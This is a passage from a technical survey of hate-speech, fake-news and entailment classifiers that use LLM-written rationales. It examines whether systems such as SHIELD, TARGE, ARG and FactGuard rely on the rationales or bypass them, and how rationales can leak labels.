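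An experiment with video clips comes closer to SHIELD's design. In *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) trained one encoder on sound and another on images, joined their vectors, and used cross-entropy to classify the clips into 309 kinds of sound. The joint model reached 99.9% accuracy on its training clips. They then froze the image encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors alone, which reached only 35% on the same clips, compared with 99% for an image encoder trained by itself. The joint model had first fitted the labels using the sound, which removed the error that would have trained the image encoder.

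The comparison with SHIELD isn't exact, because SHIELD's rationale encoder is frozen, so only the layers above it can be undertrained, and HateBERT is already heavily pretrained. Still, the gradient vanishes when the model classifies the training posts accurately. A network of HateBERT's size may well memorise its training labels even on a dataset like Twitter, where it does badly on new posts.

A joint network doesn't always rely on the stronger input, either. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports a test with three image encoders that received very unequal shares of the data. In the most uneven case, the encoder with the largest share scored 74.4% when trained alone and 2.6% as part of the joint network. The joint network had reached zero training loss before any of its encoders learned much that was useful. We therefore can't tell from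 theory alone which input SHIELD relies on.

### What would change the split

SHIELD and TARGE use AdamW, a variant of Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches a different solution from plain gradient descent, one that maximises the margin while limiting the largest weight. In the example, this makes the two weights equal and raises the rationale's share from 20% to a third, but an opposite rationale still can't flip the prediction, because 1 − 0.5 is positive. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) adds that the solution depends on the dataset and on how many examples go into each step, and in some cases matches gradient descent's.

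The size of each signal matters more. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They built datasets with two features, one larger than the other. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. If it was large enough, they did so even when it was less reliable. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of it, because neither feature was perfect and a linear model could weight each by its reliability. The exact 20% in the worked example therefore assumes that both inputs always match the label.

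In SHIELD, availability could favour either the text or the rationale. Training adjusts HateBERT, which can learn to separate hateful posts from the rest more and more widely, but leaves the rationale's encoder unchanged. If the text's signal in the worked example were 2 instead of 1, the rationale's share would drop to 6%. But the fixed answer "non-hateful" is about as easy to extract as a feature can be.

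The rationale gains the most weight from posts that the text can't classify. Suppose the text gave no signal for a tenth of the posts, while the rationale was correct for every post. Training could then reduce the error on that tenth only through w_r. By Soudry and colleagues' theorem, gradient descent would move towards putting all the weight on the rationale, though again very slowly. For this to happen in SHIELD, GPT-3.5 would have to be right about posts whose training labels HateBERT can't fit. GPT-3.5's own scores as a detector make that unlikely to happen often.

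Changing the loss has limited promise. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty on large logits, so that some error remains for training the weaker feature. In the worked example, this would limit the size of the weights but leave their ratio at 1 to 0.5, because the post and the rationale always point to the same label and the loss depends only on their combined score. Du and colleagues raised test accuracy from 49.5% to 51.4% by randomly dropping one of the two inputs during training, and to 53.5% by training each encoder to imitate one that had been trained alone. Both methods make the weaker input more informative, but neither requires the final prediction to follow it. PINTO and SCOTT, by contrast, train a model specifically to depend on its rationale.

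### TARGE

*TARGE* (Hashir et al., 2025) uses the same design as SHIELD with different components. Mistral-7B, an open LLM, writes the rationale. DistilBERT encodes the post, a frozen RoBERTa encodes the rationale, and a two-layer network classifies the joined vectors. The worked example applies equally to both systems.

TARGE's reported gains are much larger than SHIELD's. On Gab posts, accuracy rose from 80.6% with DistilBERT alone to 91.3% with TARGE, and on Twitter posts it rose from 52.3% to 62.8%. On the combined HateXplain data, TARGE scored 77.0%, against 69.8% for a BERT classifier that Mathew and colleagues trained with human rationales. On ETHOS, a set of 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit, TARGE scored 87.1%, against 80.4% for DistilBERT. The paper's text nevertheless describes TARGE's performance as "comparable" to DistilBERT's.

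A classifier that improves when given a rationale is presumably using it, so these gains are better evidence against bypass than anything in the SHIELD paper. But the baselines are weak. By Mathew and colleagues' counts, about 64% to 66% of the Twitter posts are normal, depending on whether the count includes posts on which the annotators all disagreed. Always answering "normal" would therefore beat TARGE's 62.8%. On Gab, if offensive posts count as hateful, always answering "hateful" would score about 80%, the same as DistilBERT.

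The other two comparisons are also weak. The ETHOS test set has about 125 comments, so the gain amounts to eight or nine comments. The DistilBERT score comes from the paper that introduced the dataset. The 69.8% on HateXplain is for three labels, but Hashir et al. describe a loss function for two labels.

In the architecture Hashir et al. describe, DistilBERT receives the full post during both training and prediction. This contradicts the phrase "training exclusively on LLM-generated rationales" in their conclusion. They report no test of the classifier with the rationale removed or replaced.

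### What 0.74 and 0.001 measure

Hashir et al. report faithfulness scores based on integrated gradients, an attribution method that moves the input in small steps from a blank baseline to the real text and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word at each step. Deleting the highest-scoring words lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.74 (comprehensiveness), while keeping only those words changed it by 0.001 (sufficiency). Both figures are excellent by the usual standards.

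They concern the highlighted words, however, and not the LLM's rationale as a whole. In the worked example, suppose that "vermin" is the only word in the post or the rationale that affects the prediction. Deleting it from both reduces the logit to zero and the probability from 0.94 to 0.50, a comprehensiveness of 0.44. Keeping only "vermin" leaves the probability unchanged, so the classifier passes the test on highlighted words. It does poorly on the test of the whole rationale, because deleting the LLM's rationale lowers the probability by only 0.04.

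Classifiers that receive no rationale as input can get similar scores. Mathew and colleagues used LIME to pick the five most important words in each post for an ordinary BERT classifier, which scored 0.44 on comprehensiveness and 0.008 on sufficiency. The version trained with human rationales, which also receives only the post when it predicts, scored 0.50 and 0.004. TARGE's 0.74 is higher, but the attribution method differs, and *TARGE* does not state how many words Hashir et al. deleted, from which dataset, or whether from the post, the rationale or both.

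The size of the drop is also a little strange. A probability can't exceed 1, so after an average drop of 0.74, the original label's average probability is at most 0.26, and with two labels the typical prediction must flip. A hateful post could easily flip after losing its slurs, but it is harder to see why a harmless post would look hateful after losing a few words, unless one of them was a verdict in the rationale. Perhaps the figure covers only hateful posts.

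### Rationales corrected against human answers

TARGE's main addition to SHIELD is a loop meant to remove hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by the LLM. The system compares Mistral's rationale with the human one from HateXplain. If the two rationales have an overlap similarity below 0.50, or their sentence vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.70, it keeps prompting Mistral with modified instructions until both scores reach their thresholds. Average overlap rose from 90.5% to 94.9%, and average cosine similarity from 69.0% to 72.3%.

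In PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), a reviewer objected that a rationale can cite different evidence from the annotators' without being a hallucination, as long as the post supports it. The reviewer added that the refinement "won't work" on new posts, because they have no human rationales. The published paper acknowledges that the method depends on expert annotations, which may not exist for unseen texts.

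Hashir et al. don't say whether the loop ran on the test posts. If it did, TARGE had help from human annotations of the posts it was tested on, and its accuracy on HateXplain is little evidence of how well it would classify new ones. Otherwise, the classifier was trained on corrected rationales and tested on uncorrected ones. The loop probably can't explain the gain on ETHOS, since the paper mentions labels for that dataset but no highlighted words.

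Normal posts make the problem worse. HateXplain has 7,814 of them, and Mathew and colleagues did not ask annotators to highlight anything in a post that most had judged normal. The loop therefore has nothing to compare for these posts and must skip them or follow another rule that the paper doesn't describe. If it skips them, it corrects rationales only for hateful and offensive posts. Any trace that the second prompt left in the wording, such as a different format or greater length, would then signal the label, and cross-entropy training would push the classifier to use it.

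## ARG and FactGuard: fake news detectors that take advice from an LLM

A detector can often recognise hate speech from a post's wording, but judging whether news is fake also takes knowledge of the world. An LLM has more of this knowledge than BERT, so its rationales are more likely to add something the classifier can't find in the text. ARG (adaptive rationale guidance), which predates SHIELD, and its successor FactGuard both rely on this advantage. Both also compute a weight for the LLM's advice, and this weight looks like a measure of how much the advice mattered.

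### Why GPT-3.5 became an adviser

*Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) first tested GPT-3.5 as a standalone detector on Weibo21, a set of Chinese social media posts, and GossipCop, a set of English celebrity news. With the best of four prompts, GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.725 on Weibo21 and 0.702 on GossipCop. A fine-tuned BERT reached 0.753 and 0.765, although it read at most 170 tokens of each item. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GossipCop was 81.3%, slightly below the 81.4% it would have scored by always answering "real".

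GPT-3.5's explanations looked better than its verdicts. Hu and colleagues sorted its explanations of 500 items from each dataset by perspective. Most discussed the writing, such as an urgent tone, or common sense, such as how unlikely an official is to have six wives. In about a fifth, GPT-3.5 checked facts from memory, and its verdicts on those items were worse than average, so ARG leaves fact-checking out. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Evolution*, add that an LLM that isn't updated will hallucinate about new events, a problem that would also affect ARG's common-sense rationales.

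The case for combining the models rests partly on an "oracle vote", which counts an item as correct if BERT, GPT-3.5 prompted about the writing, or GPT-3.5 prompted about common sense gets it right. The oracle vote scored 0.908 on Weibo21 and 0.878 on GossipCop. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because with only two labels, at least one of three random guesses would be right 87.5% of the time.

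### How ARG combines the news and the rationales

For each item, GPT-3.5 writes one rationale about the writing and one about common sense. One BERT turns the news into token vectors X, and another turns a rationale into token vectors R. ARG then connects them by cross-attention, written CA(Q, K, V), in which every token of Q takes a weighted average of the tokens of V. ARG does this in both directions and averages the results:

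f_news = AvgPool( CA(R, X, X) )

f_rat = AvgPool( CA(X, R, R) )

The vector f_news consists of news content, and the rationale only determines which news words count most. The vector f_rat consists of rationale content. A small network turns f_rat into a single number w, the weight on that rationale. With x as a summary vector of the news alone, and the subscripts t and c for the writing ("textual description") and common-sense rationales, the classifier receives

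f_cls = a · x + b · w_t · f_news,t + c · w_c · f_news,c

where a, b and c are learned numbers between 0 and 1. If the code follows these equations, the rationale's own content never reaches the classifier as a vector. It can change the prediction only by shifting the emphasis among the news words and by setting w. SHIELD, by contrast, passes the rationale's vector straight to its final layers.

Training adds two auxiliary losses to the usual cross-entropy:

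L = L_label + β₁ · L_usefulness + β₂ · L_judgement

For L_judgement, a small network reads R and predicts whether GPT-3.5 called the item real or fake. This loss trains ARG's rationale encoder to find the verdict in the rationale, which is the signal that causes label leakage. The verdict is usually easy to find because Hu and colleagues prompt GPT-3.5 for one, and their sample responses end with phrases like "Return 0". They don't say whether they remove these endings. The rationales in their case studies lack them, but include phrases like "not very credible", which reveal the verdict just as clearly.

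For L_usefulness, another network reads f_rat and predicts whether GPT-3.5's verdict was correct.

| Model | Weibo21 macro-F1 | Weibo21 accuracy | GossipCop macro-F1 | GossipCop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news only | 0.753 | 75.4% | 0.765 | 86.2% |
| BERT, news and rationale vectors joined | 0.767 | 76.9% | 0.777 | 87.0% |
| ARG | 0.784 | 78.6% | 0.790 | 87.8% |
| ARG without the judgement predictor | 0.773 | 77.4% | 0.786 | 88.0% |
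| ARG without the usefulness evaluator | 0.781 | 78.3% | 0.782 | 87.3% |
| ARG without either | 0.769 | 77.0% | 0.780 | 87.4% |

ARG beats BERT on both datasets, but on GossipCop it classifies only about 20 more of the 1,258 test items correctly. Just joining the vectors, as SHIELD does, gives roughly half of the improvement. Hu and colleagues call the loss from removing either auxiliary part significant, but removing the usefulness evaluator changes the number of correct classifications by only about six in each test set, and they report no spread between runs.

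### Whether the usefulness weight explains anything

ARG's equations don't support reading a weight of 0.8 on the common-sense rationale as evidence that common sense decided the case, though the design invites that reading. Separate networks predict usefulness and compute w. They share an input, but no loss pushes w to agree with the predicted usefulness. As a result, w has no defined meaning, and the usefulness score, which has one, isn't used as a multiplier. Even a large w has little effect if b is small or if f_news is short compared with x.

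The usefulness score doesn't explain much either, because it is trained to predict whether GPT-3.5's verdict was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasons. Since there are only two labels, the verdict and the score together amount to a second prediction of the label, which needs explaining as much as the first. For example, if GPT-3.5 labels an article "real" and the evaluator gives that verdict a 20% chance of being correct, the implied probability of "fake" is 80%.

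In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, a post reports that US military planes diverted 2,000 donated test kits bound for Japan. GPT-3.5 labels the post "real" in two rationales, one based on its concise style and the other on the likelihood of an honest mistake. ARG correctly labels it "fake". Hu and colleagues suggest that ARG had learned to discount rationales containing phrases such as "compact writing style", which often accompanied wrong verdicts in the training data. ARG may well have used the style rationale as a statistical clue, but a user who read the rationales to learn why ARG chose "fake" would find two arguments for "real".

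An independent experiment suggests how much ARG depends on the news text. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) replaced ARG's rationales with background information that GPT-4o wrote about each original article. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the test articles in a joyful, angry, sad or happy tone, but kept the background information the same. On PolitiFact, a political news dataset, ARG's accuracy fell from 85.6% to between 69.4% and 74.4%. A classifier that relied only on the background information would have kept its score, so the wording of the news must have determined at least 11% of the predictions. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, but ARG's accuracy also fell by 3 to 7 points on two larger datasets.

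Guo and colleagues propose a gate that controls how much of the explanation enters each news token's vector. On PolitiFact, their model's score still fell from 90.6% to between 75.6% and 83.6%. They present the gate's values as qualitative evidence that the gate adapts to each article. But the values tended to be higher for real news and more spread out for fake news, so they may reflect the label as well as the explanation's relevance.

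### FactGuard

Fake news writers can imitate the style of real news, which makes a rationale about writing style less useful. *FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that rationale with a neutral summary of the article's topic and main content, written by an LLM with 8 to 11 billion parameters. If the summary's vector is too far from the article's, a stronger LLM writes a new one. *FACTGUARD* also reuses the common-sense rationale that GPT-3.5 wrote for ARG.

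FactGuard applies cross-attention between the summary C and the rationale R:

f = AvgPool( CA(C, R, R) )

Here the rationale supplies the content, and the summary determines which parts of it count. FactGuard computes two versions of this vector, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, and joins them to the news vector:

f_cls = [ f_N ; w₁ · f₁ ; w₂ · f₂ ]

Since the news has its own path to the classifier, the dilution described for SHIELD can happen here too.

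The weights belong to a "usability" module meant to estimate how far to trust the LLM. It has two branches, one meant to reduce the LLM's influence because GPT-3.5 is poor at judging news, and one meant to increase it when common sense reveals a contradiction. The training targets don't match this description. One branch has the target 0 for every item, so a network can ignore its input and always output 0. The other has GPT-3.5's own verdict as its target, so it learns to predict that verdict rather than whether the LLM is reliable. During training, as in ARG, separate networks produce the weights that multiply the vectors. The FactGuard paper lists making this module more interpretable as future work.

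| Version of FactGuard | Weibo21 macro-F1 | GossipCop macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| News only | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Without the news | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| Without the summary | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| Without the common-sense rationale | 0.770 | 0.779 |
| Without the usability module | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| With ARG's usefulness module instead | 0.782 | 0.775 |

The full version of FactGuard reaches 80.4% accuracy on Weibo21 and 89.2% on GossipCop, both higher than ARG. Part of the lead depends on the encoder. FactGuard uses RoBERTa on GossipCop. With the BERT model that ARG used, its macro-F1 there drops to 0.784, below ARG's 0.790. On Weibo21, switching from BERT to a Chinese RoBERTa lowers the score by 0.037, more than removing the rationale does. All the FactGuard results come from a single random seed.

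The ablations are still some evidence that the model doesn't completely bypass the rationale, since removing it lowers the score by 0.031 on one dataset and 0.026 on the other. But removing it also leaves the summary with nothing to interact with. On Weibo21, a version missing either the summary or the rationale scores barely above one that uses the news alone. These comparisons also don't show whether a particular prediction would change if its rationale did. He and colleagues report no test that swaps rationales in the trained model.

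The GossipCop results are more promising. A classifier that reads only the summary and the rationale scores 0.773, slightly above one that reads only the news and 0.032 below the full system. This is close to a rationale-only design, so the classifier cannot bypass the rationale by reading the article. On Weibo21, the same restriction lowers the score by 0.083.

FactGuard's case studies show how easily a rationale can be mistaken for an explanation of the model's answer. For a post claiming that an actor's grandson caught rabies from a dog, the paper prints a rationale about "a celebrity couple and their relationship issues", identical to the one it prints for an article about the singer Rihanna. This is probably a copying error, but the commentary on the rabies post still credits the usability module with noticing the lack of a credible source, a complaint that appears in the misplaced rationale.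 That complaint fits almost any unsourced story, so its plausibility is weak evidence of how FactGuard reached its answer.

### ARG-D and FactGuard-D: students that never see a rationale

To avoid paying for LLM output on every new item, both groups also train a cheaper student by distillation, which means teaching one network to imitate another. ARG-D takes five steps:

1. Train ARG on the news and the rationales, and keep it as the teacher.
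2. Copy ARG's news encoder and classifier into the student.
3. Insert a small transformer block, the "feature simulator", between the two. With a pooling layer, it turns the news tokens into a vector f_student of the same size as the teacher's f_cls.
4. Run both networks on each training item, giving the rationales only to the teacher. Adjust the student to predict the correct label and to bring its vector closer to the teacher's, using L = L_label + λ · MSE(f_cls, f_student), where MSE is the mean squared difference.
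5. Discard the teacher and use the student on news text alone.

FactGuard-D follows the same recipe with a four-layer simulator and λ = 8, and it leaves the copied encoder and classifier frozen.

| Teacher and student | Weibo21 macro-F1 | Weibo21 accuracy | GossipCop macro-F1 | GossipCop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARG → ARG-D | 0.784 → 0.771 | 78.6% → 77.2% | 0.790 → 0.778 | 87.8% → 87.0% |
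| FactGuard → FactGuard-D | 0.801 → 0.788 | 80.4% → 79.0% | 0.805 → 0.790 | 89.2% → 88.8% |

The students score at most 1.5 points below their teachers. ARG-D keeps more than half of ARG's gain in macro-F1 over BERT, so that part of the gain doesn't require a rationale at prediction time. Some of it may come from the student's extra layers rather than the rationales, since Hu and colleagues don't report results for the same student trained without a teacher.

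ARG-D, which receives no rationale, also undermines one of the paper's arguments that ARG uses the LLM's knowledge. Of the items that ARG got right and BERT got wrong, GPT-3.5 was right from at least one perspective on 79.6%. The corresponding figure for ARG-D was 77.9%. ARG-D may have absorbed the LLM's knowledge during training, but because the two figures are so close, the overlap with GPT-3.5 can't show that ARG uses the rationale when it predicts.

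A user of either student gets a label and a probability. The students lack the modules that computed weights for the LLM's advice, and f_student can't be turned back into sentences. SHAP or LIME could still score the words of the news. The user could also ask an LLM for a rationale afterwards, but it would be commentary on the article and wouldn't explain the student's prediction. Hu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which ARG-D passes 23% of items, chosen by its confidence, to ARG. This matched ARG's full score of 0.784, but about three-quarters of predictions would still be made without a rationale.

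### Testing a rationale one step at a time

Neither group tested whether its rationales contain the reasons needed for a verdict. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examines this for LLM-written rationales about misinformation. The paper's system, LonsRex, fine-tunes LLMs with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters to write a rationale and then a verdict. It contains no encoder classifier, but its deletion test could also be run on ARG or FactGuard.

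The test splits a rationale E into steps, such as checking the source or the plausibility of a number. The contribution of step l to the verdict ŷ on claim x is

Δ_l = log P(ŷ | x, E) − log P(ŷ | x, E without step l)

This is comprehensiveness applied to one step, using log probabilities. Wang and colleagues call a rationale unnecessary if many of its steps are useless, and insufficient if too few are useful. To measure sufficiency, they keep only the κ steps with the largest contributions and look for the smallest κ that satisfies

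log P(ŷ | x, top κ steps) ≥ 0.99 · log P(ŷ | x, E)

These probabilities come from the small LLM about to be trained, not the larger LLM that wrote the rationale. The scores therefore show how the steps affect the small LLM, but they don't test whether the rationale faithfully reflects the larger LLM's reasoning.

Even when the verdict was correct, about 43% of the steps contributed negatively. Only 2.8% of rationales were sufficient with two steps, and about 12.9% with four or fewer. These sufficiency figures may be too low because the threshold is the whole rationale's log probability multiplied by 0.99. Log probabilities are negative, so this raises the threshold slightly, and the selected steps have to support the verdict better than the whole rationale does. A tolerance of 1% would need a factor of 1.01.

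To build the training set, Wang and colleagues had three larger LLMs write 948,000 rationales for 316,000 claims. They discarded rationales with wrong verdicts, ranked the rest by two scores and kept the top 200,000. The first score combines the average contribution of the steps, the share of harmful steps and the sufficiency of the best three steps. The sufficiency term works against the stated aim, because it raises the score when those three steps are not enough. The second score is meant to reward kinds of checks that recur across rationales for the same claim and contribute strongly. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four benchmarks.

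| Training data | Size | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected rationales | 200,000 | 68.0% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Correct rationales from one LLM (Qwen3-32B) | 202,000 | 64.8% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 79.9% |
| All correct rationales | 598,000 | 63.9% | 77.6% | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| Labels only | 316,000 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 77.3% | 65.1% |

The selection clearly helps, even compared with a training set of the same size. The comparison with the model trained on labels alone is less informative. That model did worse on PolitiFact++ than always answering "real", which would score 66.7%, so something other than the missing rationales probably went wrong.

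Wang and colleagues have another LLM rate the trained models' rationales for misleadingness, informativeness and readability, which mostly measures plausibility. They never apply the deletion test to these rationales. In their printed example, the 4-billion-parameter model writes that an article about coral bleaching "uses accurate statistics from 2016–2017". The article compares the current bleaching with a record set in 2017, so most of its figures must date from after 2017. A mistaken step like this could still make "real" more probable, and the deletion test would then count it as useful.

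## Entailment classifiers and explanations that give away the label

Removing the common-sense rationale lowered FactGuard's score by about three points. Explanations can have a much larger effect in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) attached explanations to such pairs, and the accuracy of BERT-style classifiers rose by as much as 29 percentage points. Classifiers that ignored the explanations would not have gained that much, so bypass is not the main worry. The classifiers may still have used only the labels that the explanations' wording gave away.

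### Large gains for encoders, losses for LLMs

Dhaini and colleagues took 840 pairs, balanced across the three labels, from e-SNLI, a dataset of image captions paired with new sentences and human explanations. They also used HealthFC, which has 750 health claims with verdicts from medical experts. In HealthFC, the claim is the hypothesis and five sentences of evidence are the premise. The e-SNLI explanations give a short logical argument, while the HealthFC explanations summarise what the medical studies found.

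Four LLMs wrote a one-sentence explanation for every item, once without examples and once after seeing four. Dhaini and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT on 80% of the items and tested them on the rest, rotating the split five times. The classifiers received the explanations during both training and testing. For comparison, three LLMs got the same explanations in their prompts without any training. The table shows the change in accuracy points compared with no explanation. Ranges span the results with and without examples.

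| Explanations written by | e-SNLI, trained encoders | e-SNLI, untrained LLMs | HealthFC, trained encoders | HealthFC, untrained LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +29 | +15 | +3 | −9 |
| GPT-4o mini | +17 to +19 | −7 | +4 to +5 | −7 to −8 |
| Llama 3 70B | +11 to +14 | −10 to −12 | +6 to +7 | +1 to +5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +8 to +9 | −14 to −16 | +4 | −4 |
| A Mistral model | +11 to +12 | −11 to −13 | +4 to +6 | −4 to −8 |

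The HealthFC gains are about as large as their standard deviations, but the e-SNLI gains are hard to attribute to chance. The small training set partly explains the e-SNLI gains, because an encoder can't learn much about entailment from 672 pairs. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the size of the gains means the encoders must have averaged 71% or less without explanations. With all 549,367 training pairs, Wiegreffe and colleagues' text-generating model reached 91.0% without explanations, and human explanations added only 7.8 points.

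The losses for untrained LLMs are odd if the explanations contain good reasons. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the explanations clashed with the LLMs' own reasoning, or that the LLMs had never learned to use them. Alternatively, the explainers' wording may have varied with the label in ways that a classifier can learn from hundreds of examples but that are of little use to an LLM that hasn't trained on them.

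As a check, Dhaini and colleagues also attached explanations chosen at random from the datasets, and accuracy was lower than with the real ones. They conclude that the content of an explanation matters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports the same ordering for DeBERTa and a large text-generating model, with human explanations best, generated ones next and random ones worst. But a random explanation has both the reasons and the wording of another item. With three balanced labels, about two-thirds of the random explanations in e-SNLI would belong to items with a different label, so a classifier that relied only on wording that gives away the label would also do badly on this check.

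### What the explainers knew

The prompts in the appendix of Dhaini and colleagues' paper include the correct label of each item, coded as a number (0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction), and instruct the explainer model that the explanation "should not explicitly hint at the label or contain the label itself". The paper gives no separate prompt for the test items, so the classifiers were tested with explanations written by a model that had been given the correct labels.

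The correct label of a new text is unknown, so the measured gains may not carry over to real use. *Beyond Surface Alignment* makes this point about human explanations, which can't be expected to be available at prediction time. The point applies equally to an LLM's explanation of a known answer.

The models sometimes hinted at the label despite the instruction not to. For the claim that masks reduce coronavirus infections, Llama 3 wrote that the claim "is supported by the evidence", which contains the correct label, "Supported". For an e-SNLI pair in which a man leaning on a pay phone is said to be standing, Gemma 2 wrote that leaning "implies he is standing", which comes close to stating the label, entailment. The hints can also suggest the wrong label. After seeing examples, Gemma 2 wrote that the evidence for the mask claim does "not explicitly state" whether the effect is large enough,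 which suggests "not enough information".

An older experiment suggests what can happen when the explainer doesn't know the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained T5, a text-generating model with 220 million parameters, to answer commonsense questions from CoS-E, the dataset with the hamburger question. It got 57.0% right without rationales. When another T5 wrote a rationale for every question from the question and the options alone, accuracy fell to 43.9%. T5 is far weaker at writing than the LLMs that Dhaini and colleagues used, so this doesn't show that their gains would vanish if the explainers didn't see the labels. Testing that would require running the explainers again without the labels.

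### How "cannot" gives away a contradiction

In an invented pair in the style of e-SNLI, the premise is "A woman is standing on a stage", the hypothesis is "The woman is sitting", and the correct label is contradiction. Dhaini and colleagues give "The person is standing, therefore they cannot be sitting" as a typical explanation, which would fit this pair with "woman" in place of "person".

The explanation contains a reason, which is that nobody stands and sits at the same time. It also contains the word "cannot". Suppose "cannot" appears in 60% of the explanations for contradictions and in 5% of those for each of the other labels. If the labels are equally common, the probability of contradiction given "cannot" is

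0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.86

A classifier can answer "contradiction" without knowing what standing is or reading the premise or the hypothesis. It would presumably give the same answer if the explanation read "The stage is wooden, therefore it cannot be sitting." This is label leakage, and a filter that searches for the word "contradiction" would miss it because the explanation never names the label.

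Explanations for neutral pairs have their own phrases that give away the label, such as "does not imply", which appears twice in the e-SNLI explanation about the child in the swing. SHIELD's "non-hateful" output gives away the label more directly. When a SHAP plot highlights a leaked label, it can look like a sensible reason.

An explanation can give away the label without a telltale word, through the order of its sentences. ECQA covers the same commonsense questions as CoS-E, with more careful human explanations. Each one first explains why the correct option is right, then why the others are wrong. Sun and colleagues gave T5 these explanations for 5% of its training questions. On new questions with explanations in the usual order, its accuracy was 93.9%. When they shuffled the sentences of each explanation, accuracy dropped to 76.7%, although every reason was still there. T5 had apparently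 learned to pick the option that came first in the explanation.

### Why a gain can't separate a reason from an answer

Researchers often measure the value of a rationale by how much it improves prediction. Write X for the text, R for the rationale and Y for the correct label. The simplest measure subtracts the accuracy of a model that reads X from that of a model that reads X and R. A finer one is the conditional information,

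I(Y; R | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label, measured here as the average of −log p for the correct label. Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.60 from the two sentences alone. Its uncertainty on that item is −ln 0.60 = 0.51. A rationale that explains why standing excludes sitting, in neutral wording, might raise the probability to 0.90. The uncertainty falls to 0.11, and the rationale earns 0.40. The rationale "This is a contradiction" might raise the probability to 0.99 and earn 0.50.

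So the empty rationale wins, and a better model or a larger dataset wouldn't change that. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so no rationale can earn more than H(Y | X), and a rationale that states the label earns exactly that much. Splitting R into a leaking part L and the remaining reasons K makes the difficulty clearer:

I(Y; R | X) = I(Y; L | X) + I(Y; K | X, L)

The gain measures only the sum. If L determines the label, the second term is zero however good the reasons are, because they can't add any information about the label.

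*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning LLMs to produce explanations along with labels improved classification, even when the explanations were random word sequences. The paper suggests that the extra words kept the models from overfitting to the labels.

In practice, leakage can account for most of an accuracy gain. Sun and colleagues hand-sorted 1,221 human rationales from CoS-E by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge. They also trained a T5 model with a rationale for every training question. The last column gives the model's accuracy on each group of test questions when it received their rationales too.

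| Kind of rationale | Share of rationales | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer, no background knowledge | 44.8% | 96.3% |
| Leaks the answer, adds background knowledge | 6.7% | 97.6% |
| Adds background knowledge without leaking | 4.8% | 71.2% |
| Neither | 43.7% | 58.0% |

Accuracy over all the questions was 78.5%, compared with 57.0% for a model trained and tested without rationales. If the model without rationales did equally well on all four groups, the rationales that leak the label account for more than 90% of the gain.

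Sun and colleagues argue that background knowledge helps even without leakage, and the 71.2% supports them, although it comes from just 59 questions. Their headline figure, a 47% improvement on that group, is less convincing because it compares a model trained with some rationales to one that had never seen any before the test. The unfamiliar rationales probably impaired the second model, since its accuracy over all the questions fell from 57.0% to 46.1% when they were added.

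Their better evidence comes from QuaRTz, a dataset whose background statements are general rules that don't reveal the answer. For a question about whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks, the statement is that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume. T5 scored 70.9% without these statements and 81.5% when it had them during training and testing. A classifier can therefore learn to use a reason, and this may well explain part of the gain in Dhaini and colleagues' experiment. It is more likely to do so on HealthFC, because the explanations there summarise long articles and the classifier sees only five sentences from each.

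In FLamE, a 2023 system by Zhou, Zhang and Tan, GPT-3 writes explanations and a smaller model such as RoBERTa trains on them. They report that FLamE was 5.7% more accurate on e-SNLI than the strongest GPT-3 model they compared it with, even though human evaluators found fault with most of the explanations.

### Should an explanation depend on the label?

One way to keep the label out of a rationale is to hide the label from whoever writes it. Wiegreffe and colleagues, in a paper first posted in 2020, tested a pipeline that does this and argued against it. They trained one T5 model to write a rationale from the input without the label, and a second to predict the label from a rationale alone. The second model was trained on human rationales, but at test time it received the first model's imitations of them. They compared this pipeline with a joint model, a single T5 that outputs a label and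 then a rationale for it.

| Accuracy | e-SNLI | CoS-E, 3 options | CoS-E, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only, no rationale | 91.0% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Human rationale only | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Pipeline (its own rationale only) | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Joint model's own label | 90.8% | 64.8% | 55.6% |

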